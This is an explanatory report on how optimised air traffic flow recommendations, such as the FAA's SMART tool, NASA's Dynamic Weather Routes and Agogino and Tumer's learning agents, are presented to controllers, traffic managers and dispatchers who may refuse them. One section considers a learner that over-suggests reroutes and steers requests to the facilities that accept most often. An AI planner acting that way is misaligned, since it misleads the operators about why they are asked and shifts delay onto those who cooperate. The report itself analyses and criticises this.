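# Showing computer-optimised flight plans to air traffic controllers: which options to present, and how people judge them

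## Who decides on routes, and what a system-wide plan contains

Air traffic management is the work of getting many aircraft through shared airspace without collisions and with no more delay than weather and demand make unavoidable. People make the decisions, and for decades computers have supplied them with forecasts, warnings and lists. Some newer systems also compute routes and departure times for many flights together and present them as recommendations, which take effect only if a person accepts them. How well this works depends a good deal on who receives the recommendation, because the people involved in a single flight have different duties, see different information and plan over very different lengths of time.

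### Controller, traffic manager, dispatcher, pilot

A controller keeps aircraft apart in one sector, a block of airspace handled by one controller or a small team. At cruising altitude in the United States, the usual minimum separation is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A jet crosses a typical sector in about ten to twenty minutes, so the controller deals with problems that are minutes away. Hall, Grigg and colleagues (2025) studied the job for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. For *Cognitive Task Analyses of Air Traffic Management (ATM) Workforce*, they spent about 60 hours observing at the Seattle, Oakland and Miami en route centers, which handle traffic between airports. A radar controller there talks to the pilots and separates the aircraft, while a radar associate handles supporting tasks so the radar controller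 can concentrate on that work.

The traffic manager sits in the same building but does different work, balancing demand and capacity across many sectors, usually some hours ahead, by delaying or rerouting flights. Hall and colleagues broke the two radar positions down into 368 tasks and the traffic management unit into 54. The counts don't measure difficulty, but they show how much the jobs differ. The FAA's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, is above the local units and manages traffic flows for the whole country.

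At the airline, a dispatcher plans the flight in the hours before departure, follows it until it lands and can ask for a new route on the way. Under American rules, the dispatcher and the captain are jointly responsible for planning an airline flight. The pilot plans for periods ranging from the next few seconds to the rest of the flight. The pilot also makes the final decision on the aircraft's safety, so a captain can decline a new route if they think it leads into a storm or leaves too little fuel.

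An error in separation can bring two aircraft dangerously close within minutes, while an error in flow management shows up later, as a queue of delayed flights, an airport with unused runway time, or a sector with more traffic than its controller can comfortably handle. Traffic managers affect the controller's work because they decide how many aircraft the controller will have to deal with an hour or two later, although they never tell a pilot to turn.

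### The terms, and a case with three flights

Sector capacity is the amount of traffic that a sector's controllers can safely handle in a given period. It depends more on their workload than on physical space. Controllers can handle more aircraft in steady cruise than aircraft climbing through one another's paths or steering around thunderstorms, so a sector's capacity can be lower in the afternoon than in the morning. FAA centers set an alert value for each sector and compare it with the highest number of aircraft forecast there in any one minute of a 15-minute period. European centers often count entries per hour instead.

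A reroute changes a flight's planned route, either before departure or in the air. A ground delay holds the flight at its departure airport until a later take-off time; waiting at the gate burns far less fuel than circling near the destination. A system-wide plan combines routes, delays, and sometimes the spacing between successive aircraft for many flights, all chosen together to serve one overall objective.

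In the simplest form of the computation, each flight *i* has a list of options, and each option *x* has a penalty *c*ᵢ(*x*), such as the minutes of delay it causes. The planner picks one option per flight to minimise the total penalty while keeping the number of aircraft in every sector and period within capacity. Without the capacity limit, each flight would take its option with the lowest penalty. Because the limit applies to all flights together, a good plan can include a route that is bad for the flight assigned to it.

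Take three flights, A, B and C, that expect to enter the same sector within the same quarter of an hour, in that order. A storm has cut the sector's capacity to two. A neighboring sector has room for one more aircraft. The options cost, in minutes of delay:

| Flight | Planned route | Detour through the neighboring sector | Wait on the ground until there is room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 15 |
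| B | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 15 |

If the traffic manager let flights in by order of arrival, A and B would go through and C would be delayed 15 minutes. The plan with the least total delay sends A around instead. This delays A by 6 minutes, although it was first in line, but spares C its 15-minute delay and doesn't affect B.

Now suppose the storm has already moved away but the forecast still shows it. The first sector's real capacity is three flights, so no flight needs to move and A's detour achieves nothing. The recommendation for A is still to go through the neighboring sector and arrive 6 minutes late. A person who sees only flight A, however experienced, cannot tell whether the detour is useful or a mistake, because the difference lies entirely outside that flight. They would need to know the expected number of flights in the first sector with and without A, the reason for the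 reduced capacity, and how much worse off B and C would be if A kept its original route.

Even with all that in view, refusing the plan could be reasonable. The sum counts every minute equally, but A may be carrying many passengers with tight connections, and A and C may belong to competing airlines. The plan is the best one for the objective the computer was given, which may differ from the interests of the one airline that flight A's dispatcher works for.

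### SMART, the American system now in operation

On 22 June 2026 the FAA announced a contract with Air Space Intelligence, a Boston software company, for two connected products. Flow Management Data and Services is to become the technical backbone of the Command Center, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), an enhancement within it, coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The 12-year contract is worth nearly $876 million, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and elsewhere were already using a similar product from the company, Flyways AI. The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, told NPR that the FAA's version is for traffic managers and leaves separation to controllers, in an interview carried in KUNR's *Do AI and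 air traffic control mix?* (2026).

Limited use began on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington. The platform combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and the number of controllers on duty. It uses these to forecast where demand will exceed capacity and to recommend routes and departure times. The FAA speaks of planning "hours, days and even weeks ahead", which is further ahead than traffic managers have usually been able to plan. Officials have said little about the method. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes it as predictive machine learning, not generative AI. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI" and, on another occasion, credited it with "super intelligence".

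According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyze the tool's output and forward recommendations to the Command Center. The Command Center sends them to individual facilities, where local management decides whether to implement them. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes the FAA as saying that its staff review all recommendations and local leaders "can choose to accept or pass on these scheduling suggestions." The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) reports that accepted reroutes then go to the airlines, which may also decline them. At the airline, the dispatcher would deal with these reroutes.

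Accounts differ on who at the facility accepts a suggested reroute. The FAA's statement says "local leadership" does. *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport*, in The Dallas Morning News, could describe only one accepted reroute, and it says "air traffic controllers" accepted it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution also reports that controllers accept the reroutes. The difference may be loose wording. But a facility manager looking at a traffic flow two hours ahead and a controller with fifteen aircraft on the screen would judge the same suggestion under quite different conditions, so research on one does not necessarily apply to the other.

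In October the FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions, and on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation, it extended the system to all 22 en route centers. The FAA credited SMART with average savings of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel on each of the 180 flights it had helped to reroute by then. That is between three and four flights a day, out of the tens of thousands that US controllers handle. On 1 December the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines, to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that he attributed the early expansion to requests from aviation stakeholders who wanted to try the tool on routes outside the capital region. He did not name any benchmarks when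 asked which ones had shown that SMART was ready.

Much of the political argument concerns the distinction between keeping aircraft apart (separation) and managing traffic flow. Bedford says that SMART runs apart from the systems in towers and en route centers and that controllers keep their authority over separation. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, replied that if this settled the matter, the aviation unions would agree, and they do not. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association says it had no part in the design, testing or introduction of SMART and cannot speak to its effect on the workforce. Bedford seems to be right on the narrow point of separation, since a scheduling suggestion cannot steer one aircraft into another. Yet the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* also claims that the tool helps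 controllers keep aircraft apart, and a bad flow plan could add to their workload. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, the FAA attributed the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, three days after the expansion, to a telecommunications failure and ruled SMART out as a contributor.

### What the public documents leave out

The only published acceptance figure comes from Delta, which supports the program. Delta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86 percent, and that 29 of its own flights had taken SMART reroutes around weather on 4 November. It did not say why the facilities turned down the other eight recommendations, or how often airlines refused a reroute after the facility had agreed. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026)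 points out that the FAA did not explain how it calculated the savings or which period it compared them with.

In each of the published successes, the rerouted flight itself benefited, so anyone looking at that flight alone could see the merit of the suggestion. A cargo flight from Tampa to Dallas-Fort Worth got a shorter route and landed 12 minutes early, and one reroute in Atlanta saved an hour. Flight A in the example above is a harder test, and the FAA's figures don't show how facilities or airlines respond to that kind of recommendation, or whether SMART has issued any. Some flights could lose time even if the average saving is 10 minutes. According to CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026), Bedford said in October that the FAA would give airlines recommendations "on their own schedules" to reduce the number of conflicts. He may have meant trades among one carrier's flights, which are easier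 to accept than a loss that benefits a competitor, but he did not say so.

The FAA does not cover the screen in its descriptions either. It does not explain whether a facility leader receives one option or several, how the system or the specialists in Washington choose what to forward, whether the display shows the effect on other flights, or what happens to the rest of a plan when one facility declines its part. More than two dozen members of Congress asked the agency related questions on 9 October, in a letter published by Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026). They asked which models SMART uses, what training staff had received, and how much weight controllers and traffic management specialists should give a recommendation against other factors. They also asked whether those people can override a recommendation that local leaders have already accepted, and whether anyone records acceptances and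 overrides. The FAA did not answer the questions about testing and training when it announced the nationwide expansion a month later. The most useful thing the agency could release is a record of which recommendations were refused, by whom and why.

### The European classification

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much they leave to the person. Its fullest account of the scheme is a concept paper from March 2024. Level 1 is assistance. A 1A system helps people take in and analyze information, and a 1B system helps them choose a decision or action. Level 2 is teaming. A 2A system carries out tasks under the person's direction, while at 2B the two work toward a shared goal and the person gives up some authority but still supervises. Level 3 systems decide and act by themselves, and a person can at most step in. A SMART suggestion that waits for a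 facility leader's consent would fall under 1B, although EASA has no authority over the FAA's software. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but in aviation it applies mostly through EASA's own rules, which must take that requirement into account. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal for such rules, with general specifications for trustworthy AI that include human factors, and took comments until February 2026. A second proposal was to adapt the specifications to separate fields, including air traffic management. None of this was binding at that stage. The 2024 paper also covers only supervised and unsupervised learning. It leaves out reinforcement learning, with which a planner might learn from difference rewards, based on how much each flight's action changes the overall result.

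## How a learner computes suggestions that people may refuse

In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts toward the actions that have brought the highest rewards. Adrian Agogino, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Kagan Tumer, at Oregon State University, applied this method to air traffic flow in a series of papers from 2007 onward. In the early papers, every choice the program made took effect in the simulation. In 2009 they had the program make suggestions that people could refuse, which changes what it should choose.

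### Learning agents at the fixes

A flight plan is largely a list of fixes, named points on the ground that the aircraft passes over in turn. In *Regulating Air Traffic Flow with Coupled Agents*, Agogino and Tumer (2008) placed learning agents (small programs, 40 of them in most experiments) at fixes and let each one influence the aircraft passing through. Placing agents at fixes, rather than making every aircraft an agent, makes it easier to match an agent's action to its result, because fixes don't move. It also lets the system switch on extra agents where a storm is building. In a short position paper, *Learning Agents for Air Traffic Coordination*, Tumer adds an organizational reason, which is that no one at the FAA does the job of a fix, so an agent there doesn't conflict with a defined human role.

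The agents had three kinds of control, and Agogino and Tumer tested each kind separately:

- With miles-in-trail, an agent sets the distance that successive aircraft must keep as they approach its fix: 0, 25 or 50 miles. Wider spacing slows the flow downstream.
- With ground delay, it holds flights that will later cross its fix for 0, 2 or 4 hours before take-off. If two agents order different delays for one flight, the shorter one applies.
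- With rerouting, it sets the probability of diverting each aircraft at its fix: 0, 50 or 100 percent.

In an American center, the person weighing such a suggestion would usually work in the traffic management unit, although the papers use the term "controllers" throughout.

### The overall score

All the agents serve one score, *G*, which combines a delay penalty *B* and a congestion penalty *C*:

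*G* = −[(1 − α)*B* + α*C*]

The weight α was 0.5. The minus sign means that a perfect day would score zero and everything worse is negative.

The program computes delay from the number of aircraft in a sector at each time step. It subtracts the number that would have been there without intervention, multiplies the difference by the time, and sums the results over all steps. If an aircraft is in the sector at step 40 instead of step 30, the sum loses 30 and gains 40, which gives ten steps of delay. This method doesn't work for a rerouted aircraft, which never reaches the sector, so rerouting has a fixed penalty of one hour.

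The congestion penalty for a sector is zero while the aircraft count *k* is within the capacity *c*. Above capacity, it is 50 × e^(0.3(*k* − *c*)) for each time step, or about 67 points for one aircraft too many and about 224 for five. This steep rise pushes the agents to reduce the count quickly in a badly overloaded sector, but a plan can still exceed capacity if the delay it saves outweighs the penalty.

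The aircraft counts come from FACET, the Future ATM Concepts Evaluation Tool, a NASA simulator that plays flight plans forward in time. The agents send it their settings, FACET simulates the traffic that results, and the program computes the score. Each agent keeps a table with one number per action, its running estimate *Q* of what that action is worth. After receiving reward *R* it updates the entry for the action it took:

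new *Q* = (1 − λ) × old *Q* + λ × *R*

With λ at 0.5, the new estimate is halfway between the old one and the latest reward. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate three times out of four and a random action otherwise, so that it keeps testing alternatives.

Because the table has no entries for weather or traffic, the agents learn good settings for one scenario by replaying it hundreds of times, and they would have to learn again for a different storm. This is closer to searching for a good plan than to acquiring the general skill of an experienced traffic manager.

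### Why a difference reward teaches faster

The remaining choice is what to use as *R*. Giving every agent the overall score *G* would reward what everyone wants to improve, but *G* also depends on what the other agents do. With 40 agents, about ten choose at random in any given run, so a sensible action often coincides with a bad score.

Agogino and Tumer used a difference reward instead:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z* − *z*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ)

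Here *z* is the whole situation, including all the agents' actions, *z*ᵢ is the action of agent *i*, and *c*ᵢ is a fixed default that replaces it (this *c* is unrelated to sector capacity). If the default is "do nothing", the second term is the score the system would have had without agent *i*, and *D*ᵢ is what the agent contributed.

In an invented example, twelve aircraft are heading for a sector with a capacity of ten, and each aircraft has an agent that decides whether to reroute it. For simplicity, the score is minus the square of the number of aircraft over capacity, minus 0.5 for each reroute. With no reroutes the score is −4. One reroute gives −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, two give −1, and three give −1.5, because the third removes an aircraft from a sector that is already within capacity.

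Under a shared reward, every agent, including those that did nothing, receives −1.5 whether one aircraft reroutes or three do, although the group needs more reroutes in the first case and fewer in the second. The difference reward separates these cases. The shared reward is −4 when no aircraft reroutes, so a lone rerouting agent receives −1.5 − (−4) = +2.5. When two reroute, each receives +0.5. When three do, each receives −0.5, which indicates that one fewer should reroute. An agent that leaves its aircraft alone always receives zero.

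The second term of the formula uses the default in place of the agent's action, so it stays the same whatever the agent does. Any change of action that raises *D*ᵢ therefore raises *G* by the same amount, so the agent also does not learn to help itself in ways that harm the system.

This method takes extra computation because the program must work out what would have happened without each agent. If the agents affect the sector counts independently of one another, the program can test each action of each agent once and combine the results. For *n* agents with *m* actions, that takes 1 + *mn* computations of the counts, or 121 for 40 agents with three actions. Agogino and Tumer also tried a version that needs less computation because it estimates the missing term from averages over past runs.

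The agents' effects are often not independent, though, because one aircraft crosses several fixes. Suppose four agents along a route each divert half the traffic that reaches them. The first three divert seven-eighths of the aircraft, so the fourth diverts only about 6 percent of the original flow. If we assumed independence, we would calculate its effect as half. Agogino and Tumer therefore grouped agents on the same route and computed effects for each combination of their actions. Two agents with three actions each have nine combinations and four agents have 81, so the method suits only small groups.

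The main test had 300 aircraft flying over five hours through two areas, one lightly congested and one heavily congested. Each method ran 30 times. With miles-in-trail, agents using any form of difference reward did considerably better than agents sharing *G*, and those did better than a Monte Carlo method, which generates plans at random and keeps the best. With ground delays, the shared reward did especially badly. If every agent holds its flights for two hours, the same queue forms two hours later, so the value of a delay depends almost entirely on what the others choose. The exact group reward did best with both miles-in-trail and ground delays. It also did best in a harder test, where too many reroutes caused a new jam elsewhere, but there the estimated version was no better than ignoring the interactions.

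In the paper's best-known result, the group method improves by up to 20 percent on earlier agent methods that ignored those interactions. *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow* (Tumer and Agogino, 2008) reports larger improvements, with up to 80 percent less congestion than with a shared reward and up to 85 percent less than with Monte Carlo estimation, which it calls a current industry approach. Monte Carlo estimation takes the best of a batch of random plans, so it is a weak baseline. Operations researchers had been solving flow problems since the 1990s with integer programming, which searches systematically for the best plan, but it is not among the six methods in the 2008 comparison. The experiments are good evidence that difference rewards work better than shared ones, but much weaker evidence that learning works better than other ways of computing a plan.

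### From orders to suggestions

In the work described so far, an agent's order takes effect. Agogino and Tumer (2009) dropped that assumption in *Learning Indirect Actions in Complex Domains*. They objected to automated systems that exclude controllers, partly because such systems may not cope with sudden developments and partly because full automation was politically charged. Their agents make suggestions to human controllers, so an agent's choice affects traffic only indirectly, through other agents, the controllers and the environment.

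Learning is harder when controllers can ignore suggestions, because an agent may get a poor result after suggesting an excellent reroute, or a good result after suggesting a foolish one. Agogino and Tumer also expected partial participation, in which only some controllers would follow the suggestions. They wrote of controllers being "willing or able" to follow. Willingness and ability are worth distinguishing, because a controller who has no time to read a suggestion has not judged it to be wrong.

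If a difference reward uses "no suggestion" as its default, an agent earns zero when the controller ignores it, because the traffic is exactly what it would have been anyway and the two terms cancel. Under a shared reward, the same agent would be rewarded or penalised for everyone else's work. A difference reward also gives the agent nothing when a controller accepts a suggestion to reroute a flight they were about to reroute anyway, because the suggestion changed nothing. A simulator can calculate the difference by running the day again without the suggestion, but in live operation nobody observes what the controller would otherwise have done. A system trained on acceptances alone could therefore learn to recommend what people already intended.

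Agogino and Tumer tested the approach with historical traffic data and simulated flow around New York. The agents improved system-wide performance by up to 20 percent over human controllers alone. The match with the 2008 figure is a coincidence, since the baselines differ. The benefit declined gradually as fewer controllers followed the suggestions, so introducing the system at one facility at a time could still be useful.

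The value of the 20 percent figure depends on what stood in for the human controllers. A stand-in that reacts late, or looks only at its own sector, is easy to beat. Real traffic managers phone neighboring units, remember last week's storm and know which airline will object. The comparison would be convincing if real traffic managers had handled the same New York scenarios with and without the suggestions, but a simulation of traffic flow cannot test that. Agogino also worked on modelling the people involved. In *Predicting Pilot Behavior in Medium Scale Scenarios Using Game Theory*, Yildiz, Agogino and Brat write that interactions between automation and people are complex and unpredictable, which makes new automation hard to validate. They expect validation to be even harder for technologies that change the behavior of pilots, controllers and airlines together.

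The gradual decline is also hard to apply to people who read each suggestion and refuse some of them, because the experiments varied only how many controllers follow the suggestions at all. Suppose a plan contains ten reroutes that help the rerouted flight itself, and ten like flight A's detour in the earlier example, which delays A by six minutes and saves C fifteen. If half the facilities take no part, roughly half of each kind is carried out. If every facility takes part but refuses whatever looks bad for the flight in front of it, all ten of the second kind are lost. Acceptance is about 50 percent in both cases, but in the second case the plan has lost the reroutes that required a system-wide computation. The reasons for refusals, which a later section covers, are therefore as important for the learner as their frequency.

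The press presented the work as nearly ready for use. Wood (2010), in *New ATC system could save billions*, reported that the developers had recently adapted the system for voluntary use by controllers. Johnson (2010), in *NASA proposes new air traffic control system*, gave the example of a flight whose destination is backed up. An agent suggests that the flight wait a few minutes at the gate, and a person at the departure airport decides, using knowledge of that airport that the agent may lack. Tumer told Johnson that people already made such recommendations in individual cases, and that the aim was to make them standard procedure. Johnson's article also presented the 20 percent as a possible efficiency gain for American air traffic control, although the figure came from a simulation of only the New York area.

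### Twelve aircraft, with refusals

The twelve-aircraft example shows how refusal changes the best plan. The capacity is still ten, the penalty is still the square of the excess, and each reroute still subtracts 0.5 from the score, but now only if somebody accepts it. If everyone always complies, the planner should make two suggestions, for a score of −1.

Now let each suggestion have a 0.6 chance of acceptance, independently of the others. With two suggestions, both go through 36 percent of the time (score −1), exactly one does 48 percent of the time (−1.5), and neither does 16 percent of the time (−4). The expected score is 0.36 × (−1) + 0.48 × (−1.5) + 0.16 × (−4) = −1.72. The same calculation for other numbers of suggestions gives:

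| Suggestions | Score if all comply | Expected score at 0.6 | Chance the sector stays over capacity | Chance of at least one needless reroute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.50 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.72 | 64% | 0% |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.44 | 35% | 22% |
| 4 | −2.0 | −1.46 | 18% | 48% |

Three suggestions are best, one more than the sector needs, because people may refuse some of them. Airlines likewise sell more seats than an aircraft has because some passengers don't turn up. Agents that learn from filtered outcomes can find this number by trial and error. When two agents are already making suggestions, a third gains 0.28 points on average by joining them, while a fourth would then lose about 0.01.

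An acceptance rate of 0.6 is plausible for a system like SMART, where both the facility and the airline must agree to a reroute. Delta reported that facilities around Atlanta accepted 86 percent of recommendations. If airlines then agreed to 70 percent of those (an invented figure, since nobody has published the actual rate), both would accept about 60 percent. The third suggestion is worth making only when the overall acceptance rate is below about 78 percent, so at 86 percent two suggestions would again be best.

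### Whether a system should over-suggest

Three suggestions score better than two only if refusals are independent, and they often won't be. One facility leader may decide on all the reroutes together, or the detour may run close to a storm that every captain can see. In the extreme case, everyone accepts with probability 0.6 and otherwise everyone refuses. Two suggestions then score −2.2 on average and three score −2.5. An extra suggestion helps if one person refuses, but not if everyone does. The average acceptance rate alone is therefore not enough to determine whether over-suggesting helps.

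The table assumes that all the suggestions go out at once. If the planner can ask about one flight at a time, wait for each answer and stop once two have accepted, it never causes a needless reroute. With up to four flights to ask, the expected score is −1.15, better than the −1.44 from three simultaneous suggestions. SMART works hours ahead, so there is often time for this, but a controller with only minutes may not have it. Each answer also takes some attention, however far ahead the planning is done.

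Over-suggestion can also reduce operators' trust. A recommendation to reroute a flight normally means that the reroute is needed, but with over-suggestion it means that the reroute is needed if enough other people refuse. In the example, about one time in five all three facilities accept, and one flight takes a longer route unnecessarily. The people who accepted can see afterward that the sector had a free slot. They can't tell whether the extra reroute was deliberate or the result of a bad forecast, and either is a fair reason to be more skeptical next time.

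If people do become more skeptical, the acceptance rate falls, and the planner's best response is to over-suggest even more. Below roughly 59 percent acceptance, four suggestions beat three, and with four there is already nearly an even chance of a needless reroute. Each side responds sensibly to the other, but the result gets worse for both. Tumer writes in his position paper that many learning algorithms have guarantees only if the environment stays stationary, and that human decisions are among the things that change it. The acceptance rate depends partly on the suggestions, so a planner can't treat it as a fixed property of the people.

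A learner that tracks acceptance by facility or airline would also tend to send its requests to those that accept most often. This raises the score in the short run, but it also puts the most delay on those who cooperate most, which gives them a reason to cooperate less once they notice.

Sending extra suggestions all at once, in case some are refused, is hard to defend when there is time to ask in sequence. When there isn't, the display could label a spare suggestion "needed only if another facility declines". The operator can then accept conditionally, and the system cancels the reroute if the other facilities accept. This keeps most of the protection against refusals without misleading operators about why they are being asked.

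A hard capacity limit sharpens the conflict. In the example, excess traffic only incurs a penalty, so the planner can accept a 35 percent chance of an overloaded sector. If it had to keep the sector within capacity at least 95 percent of the time, at the same acceptance rate, it would need six suggestions to obtain two reroutes. *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem*, by Curran, Agogino and Tumer, extends difference rewards from soft penalties to limits that a plan may not break. Suggestions alone cannot guarantee that a plan stays within such limits, so somebody must have the authority to impose a delay when too few people accept.

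### Larger systems, and the one in service

Later work in the same line dealt mainly with scale. *Distributed Coordination of Agents For Air Traffic Flow Management* extends the method to the entire US airspace, with more than six thousand aircraft in an hour, and uses estimated and modified rewards to keep the computation manageable. Refusals are harder to handle in a larger plan, because more of its parts depend on one another and more people can refuse one. Agogino and Tumer's 2009 paper makes refusal part of the learning problem, whereas their 2008 experiments assume that every order takes effect.

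More people handle a SMART recommendation than Agogino and Tumer described. The FAA has not said whether the software learns from what happens at each stage, or whether it allows for refusals when it forecasts a recommendation's effect. If it assumes that everyone will accept, it will tend to overestimate how much traffic will leave a crowded sector, and the traffic manager there should plan for more flights than forecast. If it allows for refusals, it may propose more reroutes than the sector needs, to make up for those that are refused. A facility leader deciding on one flight would want to know which it does. The FAA could answer that without disclosing anything else about the algorithm.

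## Which decisions in a system-wide plan are put to one person

If each of 20 flights can take one of four routes, there are 4²⁰ possible joint plans, or about 1.1 trillion, which is far too many for a person to compare. A computer can pick out one good plan, but even that is too much for a person to review in full. It contains 20 routes and 190 pairs of flights that might conflict, and the number of aircraft in each sector depends on all the routes. Checking the pairs alone, at ten seconds each, would take more than half an hour, and the aircraft would have moved on by then. A system that needs a person's consent therefore has to request it for parts of the plan.

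### Ways to cut the plan down

Dividing by sector works well if the pieces are independent. If the 20 flights form two groups of ten that never use the same airspace, the planner can settle each group separately, and the number of plans to consider falls from 1.1 trillion to about 2.1 million. Real sectors are less separate, because every aircraft that leaves one enters another. Smith, Billings and colleagues (1999), in *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System*, describe the American system as assuming that tasks are nearly independent, so that if each person does their own task well, the whole should work well enough. Where tasks interact, either a procedure must require people to talk to each other or someone must realise that they should.

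Dividing the plan by flight suits a dispatcher, who knows each flight's fuel, connections and whole route, but not what other airlines are about to do. Setting a minimum expected benefit further shortens the list of changes shown.

Another approach is to show only the flights whose routes the plan changes. If 14 of the 20 keep the routes they filed, six decisions remain, which a person can manage. But six yes-or-no answers can combine in 64 ways, and a planner that assumes compliance has checked only the one in which every answer is yes. The shorter list also hides the flights that the planner doesn't change, so the reviewer is unlikely to notice one that should have been rerouted. Smith and colleagues raise a similar worry about automatic alerts, because a rule that detects a missing action is harder to write than one that detects a change.

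### Dynamic Weather Routes: a threshold and a ranked list

In July 2012, NASA began testing a threshold in live operations with American Airlines. Its tool, Dynamic Weather Routes (DWR), looks for airborne flights that are still flying around a storm that has moved. It searches for large bends in a flight's planned route, tries a direct path to a fix further along, and adds up to two waypoints if the direct path meets weather. If the direct path would save at least five minutes, allowing for wind, the flight goes on a list and a cash-register sound alerts the staff. According to Tech Briefs, the list puts the flights with the largest potential savings first.

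The reviewers were the airline's air traffic control coordinators, licensed dispatchers who deal with the FAA. A coordinator could edit the route before taking it to the dispatcher in charge of the flight, at first by carrying a printed screenshot across the room. If the dispatcher agreed, the crew received a message and could ask the controller for the change. The coordinator, dispatcher, crew or controller could therefore stop a suggestion. The airline had also agreed with the Fort Worth en route center not to request routes through a sector forecast to exceed its capacity within 30 minutes.

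*Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) reports on the first three months. The tool flagged 637 flights, and staff had time to examine 156. Of these, they accepted 71, some after editing, and closed 67 without a verdict, perhaps often because the route might become usable later. The acceptance rate was 45 percent of all the flights examined, or 80 percent of the 89 that received a verdict.

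The accepted routes were expected to save 470 minutes. The researchers could confirm that 11 flights changed course because of DWR, saving 78 minutes (the paper's cover abstract gives 12 flights and 67 minutes). They counted a flight only if both the coordinator's comments mentioned a request and the center's records showed a matching change.

If the 2012 list was already in the order that Tech Briefs describes, the ranking had little effect on which flights staff opened. They opened 156 flights, which made up 24 percent of those flagged and about 23 percent of the potential minutes saved. The unopened flights had a slightly higher average potential saving, about 8.5 minutes against 7.7. Staff probably opened whatever appeared when they had a moment free. A ranking helps only if somebody works down it, and the flights kept moving before staff got to them. One coordinator reported that a saving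 shrank from 2.9 minutes to 1.2 by the time the new route took effect.

The pattern held as the trial grew. McNally, Gong and Sahlman, in *Integration of Dynamic Weather Routes Automation with Air/Ground Data Communications*, cover January 2013 to September 2014:

| Stage | Share that got through |
|---|---|
| Airline staff evaluated the suggestion | 22% of suggestions |
| Dispatchers accepted it | 62% of those evaluated |
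| The saving appeared in the flight's actual route | 37% of the minutes accepted and sent to crews |

Multiplied together, these shares come to about 5 percent. This matches the totals, since DWR advised 62,899 minutes of savings and American's flights realised 3,290 of them, on 526 flights. *Dynamic Weather Routes* (Lee, Gong and colleagues, 2015) reports that realised savings had reached 3,949 minutes on 624 flights by December 2014. More suggestions went unused because nobody looked at them than because somebody rejected them. A higher threshold would have shortened the list, but it would also have discarded small savings that staff could have approved on a quiet day. A threshold that rises when the reviewer is busy would fit these figures better than a fixed five minutes.

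Some of the realised savings would have happened anyway, since pilots and controllers shorten routes without any tool. Two comparisons suggest a modest net effect. American's flights saved about 20 percent more than other airlines' flights when the tool was in use, according to NASA's abstract of *Dynamic Weather Routes*. In a workshop talk, McNally (2013) reported a 10 percent gain on heavy-storm days when staff used the tool, compared with similar days when they didn't. Neither comparison was randomised. The airlines fly different routes, and staff may well have skipped the tool on the worst days.

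The rule also selected many flights that were unaffected by storms. Borchers et al. (2014) examined 752 accepted suggestions from 2013 and found that most of the potential savings came from direct routes in clear weather. These savings are still useful to the airline, but the trial was therefore partly a test of offering people shortcuts.

DWR's larger limitation for a system-wide plan is that it flagged a flight only when that flight would gain. It would never list flight A from the earlier example, which loses six minutes so that flight C can save fifteen. A filter based on each change's contribution to the whole plan, as in a difference reward, would show A with a benefit of nine minutes. The 62 percent acceptance rate applies to suggestions that help the reviewer's own flight, so we have no reason to expect the same rate for suggestions like A's.

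Air Space Intelligence's Flyways AI also suggests routes to dispatchers at Alaska Airlines. When a company claims savings for such a tool, it may be counting routes the software found, routes dispatchers accepted or routes aircraft flew. In the NASA trial, the software found 19 times the savings that flights realised.

### When people accept half of a swap

DWR's suggestions are mostly independent of each other, so refusing one loses only the saving on that flight. In a joint plan, one refusal can make another person's acceptance harmful. Suppose that two neighboring sectors, east and west, each hold ten aircraft, their limit. The plan moves one flight from east to west and another from west to east, because this gives each a shorter path around a storm. If both changes go ahead, or neither does, each sector still has ten aircraft. If only the first goes ahead, west has 11, one over its limit.

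A high acceptance rate doesn't prevent this. If each of the two changes independently has an 80 percent chance of acceptance, exactly one goes ahead 32 percent of the time. The risk is greater in longer chains. If five full sectors each pass one flight to the next in a ring, the plan is safe only when all five changes go ahead or none does, which happens about a third of the time at the same acceptance rate.

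If the linked changes are bundled into a single decision, the reviewer accepts both or neither. This rules out the 11-aircraft sector, provided that the aircraft fly the bundle as approved. But an objection to either change means rejecting both. If each change independently has an 80 percent chance of being accepted, a bundle of two is accepted 64 percent of the time and a bundle of five 33 percent. The reviewer also has to understand two flights and two sectors instead of one of each. If no single person has authority over both changes, the system must hold the first acceptance until the second arrives, and a controller with aircraft approaching a storm may not be able to wait.

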